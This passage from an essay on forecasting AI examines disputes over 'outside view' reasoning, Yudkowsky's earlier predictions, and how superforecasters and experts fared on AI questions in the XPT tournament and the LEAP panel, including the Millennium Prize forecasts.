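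Tetlock's remark that uniqueness is a matter of degree, which also appears in Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, is a good reply to anyone who says that history is irrelevant to AI because AI is unique. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, who also thinks in degrees. In his dialogue, the sleep of many humans is a good guide to another human's sleep, a worse guide to a cat's, and a very poor guide to death. If uniqueness is a matter of degree, so is the value of a base rate, and a forecaster should be more willing to move away from one that is based on less similar cases.

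Yudkowsky's dialogue treats the existence of many rival reference classes as a warning sign, but how much their answers differ seems a better one. Any forecast can draw on several classes, so their availability alone doesn't make reference class tennis a problem. When analysts assessed Iraq's weapons before 2003, all the candidate base rates were low enough to cast doubt on their confidence, whereas the candidates for AI point to completely different futures.

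### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

If people are to rely more on causal reasoning about AI, its record matters too. Ben Garfinkel (2022), a researcher on AI governance, examined part of Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. His examples include these:

- In an essay that he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. By default, he expected it to cause human extinction.
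- In 2001, he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could reprogram itself. By Garfinkel's reading, it would need little computing power and would take over the world soon afterwards.

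Hanson put more weight on computing power and on "content", roughly what people now call data. Garfinkel thinks progress since then fits Hanson's side better, although he notes that Hanson also praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. By late 2026 the picture is more mixed. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on AI speeding up AI research, much like the feedback loop Yudkowsky described. But this is happening at large companies with enormous computing power rather than in a basement.

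Garfinkel wrote the post because Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and he worried that people were taking Yudkowsky's word for it. His own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage. He admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full list would look better. Later, he also conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim, that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of others who have thought about the subject for a long time. He still believed Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

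One critic replied that people who propose new ideas will have mixed records, and that people with cleaner records have mostly made no big claims. Garfinkel answered that being original doesn't make someone reliable. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

These forecasts don't affect the argument about barrels, since someone can be wrong about nanotechnology and right that farming reveals little about AI. But they do affect how far to trust the causal reasoning that Yudkowsky recommends instead. The two early forecasts with dates are the kind of precise prediction he later avoided, and he has disavowed his work from before 2003. The basement scenario is harder to discount, because it came from the same causal reasoning he was defending in 2010.

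Garfinkel's argument is a sort of outside view, with Yudkowsky's earlier predictions as the reference class. Those predictions resemble his current ones more closely than farming resembles AI. But Garfinkel knew how the predictions had turned out when he chose his examples, so they can't give a base rate for how often Yudkowsky is wrong.

### Kokotajlo's case against the term

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) recommended that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" altogether. He was not giving up on base rates, and wrote "I love reference classes!" His complaint was that people, himself included, had stretched the term far beyond them. From memories of hundreds of conversations, he listed what they had used "outside view" to mean, including:

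- reference class forecasting
- trend extrapolation
- an intuitive average of several methods
- a correction for some suspected bias
- deference to experts, markets or conventional wisdom
- distrust of ideas that sound weird
- a prior, even one that came from a gut feeling

His list for "inside view" was just as mixed. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI will arrive was on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

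Suppose that someone says, "On the outside view, AGI soon is unlikely." They might mean a base rate, such as Davidson's. A listener can then ask which cases he used and how he got a number from them. (Kokotajlo cites Davidson's classes as an example of the term used well, so even the good examples contain a lot of judgment.)

Or the speaker might mean that most experts expect AGI to take a long time. The strength of that support depends on how reliable the experts are, so the listener should ask who they are, how well they have predicted AI so far and whether they still think so. Several prominent forecasters moved their dates forward in November 2026 alone.

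The speaker might also mean only that AGI sounds like science fiction. The argument then rests on a feeling that strange claims are usually false. That may be true, but nobody has counted how many are. The feeling also gives little reason to doubt that AGI will arrive "soon" in particular, since it counts against AGI in 2060 almost as much as against AGI in 2030.

If "the outside view" means trend extrapolation, the sentence may even be false. The AI Futures Project gets its early dates partly by continuing recent trends, so the outside view in that sense now favours AGI soon. Two people could both appeal to "the outside view" and reach opposite conclusions without noticing that they had used different methods.

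Kokotajlo's deeper worry was that people were extending the good reputation that reference classes had earned in experiments to everything else on the list. His example is someone who suspects a bias in one direction and moves their estimate the other way, "in accordance with the outside view". In the original method, past cases determine the size of the correction, but this person guesses it and ignores any biases in the opposite direction from the one they suspect. After a comment from Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo added that some so-called reference class forecasting is really analogy, which relies on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Hanson's jumps and Yudkowsky's two-member class are both analogies.

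Kokotajlo proposes that people name the method they are using. They can say that they are deferring to the markets, extending a trend or making a wild guess, or that they see no good reference class for AGI and will use something else.

Two LessWrong users later reviewed the post and defended the term. One argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that those concepts are still useful. On LessWrong, to "taboo" a word had meant avoiding it temporarily to remember why it was needed, and this reviewer thought a permanent ban missed the point. "Taboo the outside view" had become a slogan that, as the reviewer remembered it, tended to make conversations worse. The reviewer thought it would be enough to pause before using the term and to ask other people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this milder version "very sensible" but stood by his own stronger version. He thought the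 disagreement depended on what happens in practice. He had heard reports both ways, and suggested that a poll would be the ideal way to find out.

The other reviewer liked the post but kept using both terms. This reviewer wrote that the methods on the "outside" list involve looking for patterns, while those on the "inside" list involve looking at mechanisms, and that it helps to know which kind of argument one is hearing. That distinction is real, and Kokotajlo had allowed in the post that the items might have something in common. In his answer to the first review, he said there was no good evidence that the common element matters for how far to trust a method. The second reviewer didn't claim that it did, and explicitly rejected the idea that "outside" means "backed by science", so the remaining disagreement is mostly about vocabulary.

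People still use the term in the wider sense. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives "the Outside View argument" as one reason advanced AI might not arrive until after 2045. He explains in brackets that he means the disagreement of some smart people, such as the team who regard AI as a normal technology. This is deference and involves no reference class. But his explanation is all that the first reviewer asked for, and he lists the argument separately from the heuristic that nothing ever happens.

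## How superforecasters' forecasts about AI have fared

In the forecasts about AI that can be checked so far, superforecasters have mostly underestimated AI systems. At first they were further off than the specialists, though they have done better on the economy. It is harder to say how much of the error comes from using base rates, because people who relied on trends or on their knowledge of the field often underestimated AI systems too.

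### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It wanted to learn whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was linked to particular views on long-term ones. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, partly in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good written explanations.

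Nobody can wait until 2100 to score a forecast. For questions beyond 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Rose Hadshar, also writing with the institute, gives these medians for AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
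| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

The right-hand column comes from only about 30 people. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the two sides barely changed their views over four months of argument.

Hadshar also summarises the teams' written reasons, which show that the superforecasters' 0.38% is not simply a base rate, even though superforecasters are known for using base rates. Only one of the main arguments for low risk, that people have a poor record of forecasting advanced AI, resembles a base rate. It is a milder version of taw's argument about failed prophecies. The other sceptical arguments were mostly about causes: killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, millions of people live in remote places, and humans would defend themselves and regulate AI. People on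 the other side could also cite a track record, since recent AI progress had been faster than predicted.

### The first results

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. On four AI questions, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
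|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were clearly worse.

Forecasts about green technology were instead too optimistic, though the superforecasters' were less so than the experts'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A general doubt about fast technical progress would have made the superforecasters less accurate on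 AI and more accurate on hydrogen, which may partly explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the questions.

The institute also tested two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change was sensible for most of the tournament, but it hurt accuracy most on the AI questions.

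### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its monthly surveys ask experts and the public what they expect of AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. One panellist, the writer Benjamin Todd, later checked his own forecasts and other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most. He finds that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

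One question was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Another was about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| Question | Panel's forecast | Todd's own forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
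| METR time horizon at end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly rate of AI company revenue at end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | $225 billion for leading AI companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July |

The panel's METR figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. When that survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured horizon was an hour and a half, and it doubled before the survey closed three weeks later. Todd's forecast of 6 hours looks much better, but his revenue forecast was probably too high.

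These METR forecasts don't fit Todd's ranking, because the superforecasters' median was slightly above the experts'. The superforecasters also expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose about twice as much as the experts'. The superforecasters were behind the experts in 2022, but by 2026 they had roughly caught up, and on some questions had passed them.

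Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd, who expected the same, finds that it hasn't had one. The status-quo forecast was right about the economy, even though AI improved faster than almost everyone had predicted.

### The Millennium Prize question

The panel used base rates most plainly on a question about mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters gave similar figures. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Its AI had found the proof, and a computer had checked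 it.

Many people with low forecasts had pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years, which is 4% a year, or a little under 20% over five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, says that the problems are much older than the prizes, about 100 years old on average. One solution in 100 years is 1% a year, or about 5% over five years, so the choice of starting date changes the forecast fourfold. The panel's medians for 2030 were just over 20%, close to the result of the 25-year count, though this may be a coincidence, since that count includes solutions by anyone.

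Mayland gave most weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge how seriously to take this, and arrived at 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of the question's rules. LEAP counts a problem as solved when the Clay institute does, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A proof published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve as "no" and Mayland's forecast will earn a nearly perfect score. The forecast was a good answer to the question as written, but it would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know when AI would be able to do such mathematics.

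In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. He counts this as a miss, so the question presumably didn't depend on the two-year wait. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which methods that work everywhere else seem to fail. The AI forecasters he has in mind now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but they have also underestimated AI.

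### What went wrong

The mathematics question offers the strongest case that base rates led forecasters astray. The count of solved problems describes what human mathematicians had managed, so it was little help in predicting what a new kind of solver would do. The question plainly failed Yudkowsky's condition that roughly the same causes must produce the old cases and the new one. According to LEAP, people with high forecasts mostly ignored the count or argued that AI had changed the situation. Even the 5% forecast for 2026 is close to the historical rate of 4% a year, as if the previous few years of AI progress had hardly mattered, though the forecasters may have reached it in another way. Their written reasons are also imperfect evidence, because someone who already doubts that AI can do original mathematics may cite "one in 25 years" to support that doubt.

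But heavy use of base rates doesn't have to produce low forecasts. In *A Superforecaster's View on AGI* (March 2025), Malcolm Murray calls looking at historical base rates, and weighting them heavily, arguably the most important superforecasting technique, and adds that choosing the base rate involves important decisions. The blog post *Superforcasting the future of AI* (2025) quotes his results, which include a 60% chance that by the end of 2030 an AI would do every digital cognitive task at least as well as the best human, as quickly and as cheaply, and a 90% chance that US GDP would grow by less than 19% in every year until then. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022 the tournament's superforecasters put a 1% chance on the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming by 2030 that AGI exists. The two questions aren't identical, and Murray had seen more than two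 further years of progress, but the gap is very large for people who share a method.

Todd's own error had a different cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose some ability doubles every year on the old trend and quadruples every year on the new one. After two years, it has grown 4-fold or 16-fold. A forecaster who splits the difference at three doublings predicts 8-fold growth, which is half the actual growth if the faster trend continues. This is ordinary caution about a short run of data, and it would have helped if progress had slowed again. The mistake was in extrapolating a trend, so it isn't evidence for or against using reference classes.

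Todd also misjudged the shape of progress on tests. He had been treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, but on a logarithmic scale it is as big as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes in late 2025.

Superforecasters' unfamiliarity with AI probably explains part of the 2022 result, when they gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave 24.6%. It explains much less of the later results. The superforecasters and experts on LEAP gave almost the same odds on the Millennium problems. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054, nearly three decades too late.

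### How much the misses prove

Alexander reports that some experts see no anomaly. Their view has some merit, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and if they never happened, 5% would be too high. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem does favour anyone who had said 50% over anyone who had said 5%, by a factor of ten. But few people had said 50%, and it is easy to pick them out afterwards. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Todd himself had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

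Several misses look much worse than one only if they are independent. If the tournament's four AI outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, which would be very hard to defend. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so they weren't independent. If a single cause had settled them all at once, the joint probability could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four individual probabilities. That is still a bad result, but it is closer to one large surprise than to four.

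The common cause is less of an excuse when forecasters keep making the same mistake. Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI every year, and people who have been surprised by fast progress once can allow for it the next time. LEAP's superforecasters did revise upwards, though the 5% in summer 2026 suggests that top forecasters still hadn't allowed for enough progress.

Forecasters can sometimes predict near-term AI progress accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey that asked for the scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. The best FrontierMath score had been 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 24% after. The median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and on Cybench, which tests hacking (62% against 82%). Even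 in these much better forecasts, the larger errors were underestimates.

### From benchmarks to extinction

Superforecasters' errors about AI's abilities weaken one reason for their low estimates of its dangers, the belief that sufficiently advanced AI would be slow to arrive, but they don't show that those estimates are wrong. A survey after the 2022 tournament asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and then estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the gap between the groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of their disagreement was therefore about what would happen once AGI existed, which scores on mathematics tests can't settle.

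The comparison is rough, because the follow-up question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. AGI "by 2070" could also mean AGI in 2030 or in 2069. Someone who now expects AGI within a year or two, with little time to prepare, could reasonably give a higher probability of extinction than people who were imagining it arriving in the 2060s.

The institute hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how worried they were about AI. But those questions also covered topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so this is a poor test of whether the people who foresaw AI's progress were right to worry.

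People who defer to superforecasters on extinction sometimes call this taking the outside view, one of the looser uses on Kokotajlo's list. It is fair to argue for deferring to them on the grounds that they have good records, that they spent months on these questions, and that a catastrophe would depend partly on wars, governments and regulation, which are closer to what they usually forecast. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that the people with the best records on AI have mostly been right about what the technology would do, and that their predictions about politics and culture have been much worse. Having foreseen today's models therefore doesn't show that an insider can predict how governments will respond to them.

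Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within about a year, and Tetlock himself doubts that such skill extends to forecasts decades ahead. Participants with the highest reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk, but those scores reward guessing what other participants think, so they don't establish long-range accuracy. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

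When the institute asked the superforecasters how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different threats to humanity, they gave AI the largest share, so deferring to them would not make AI a low priority.
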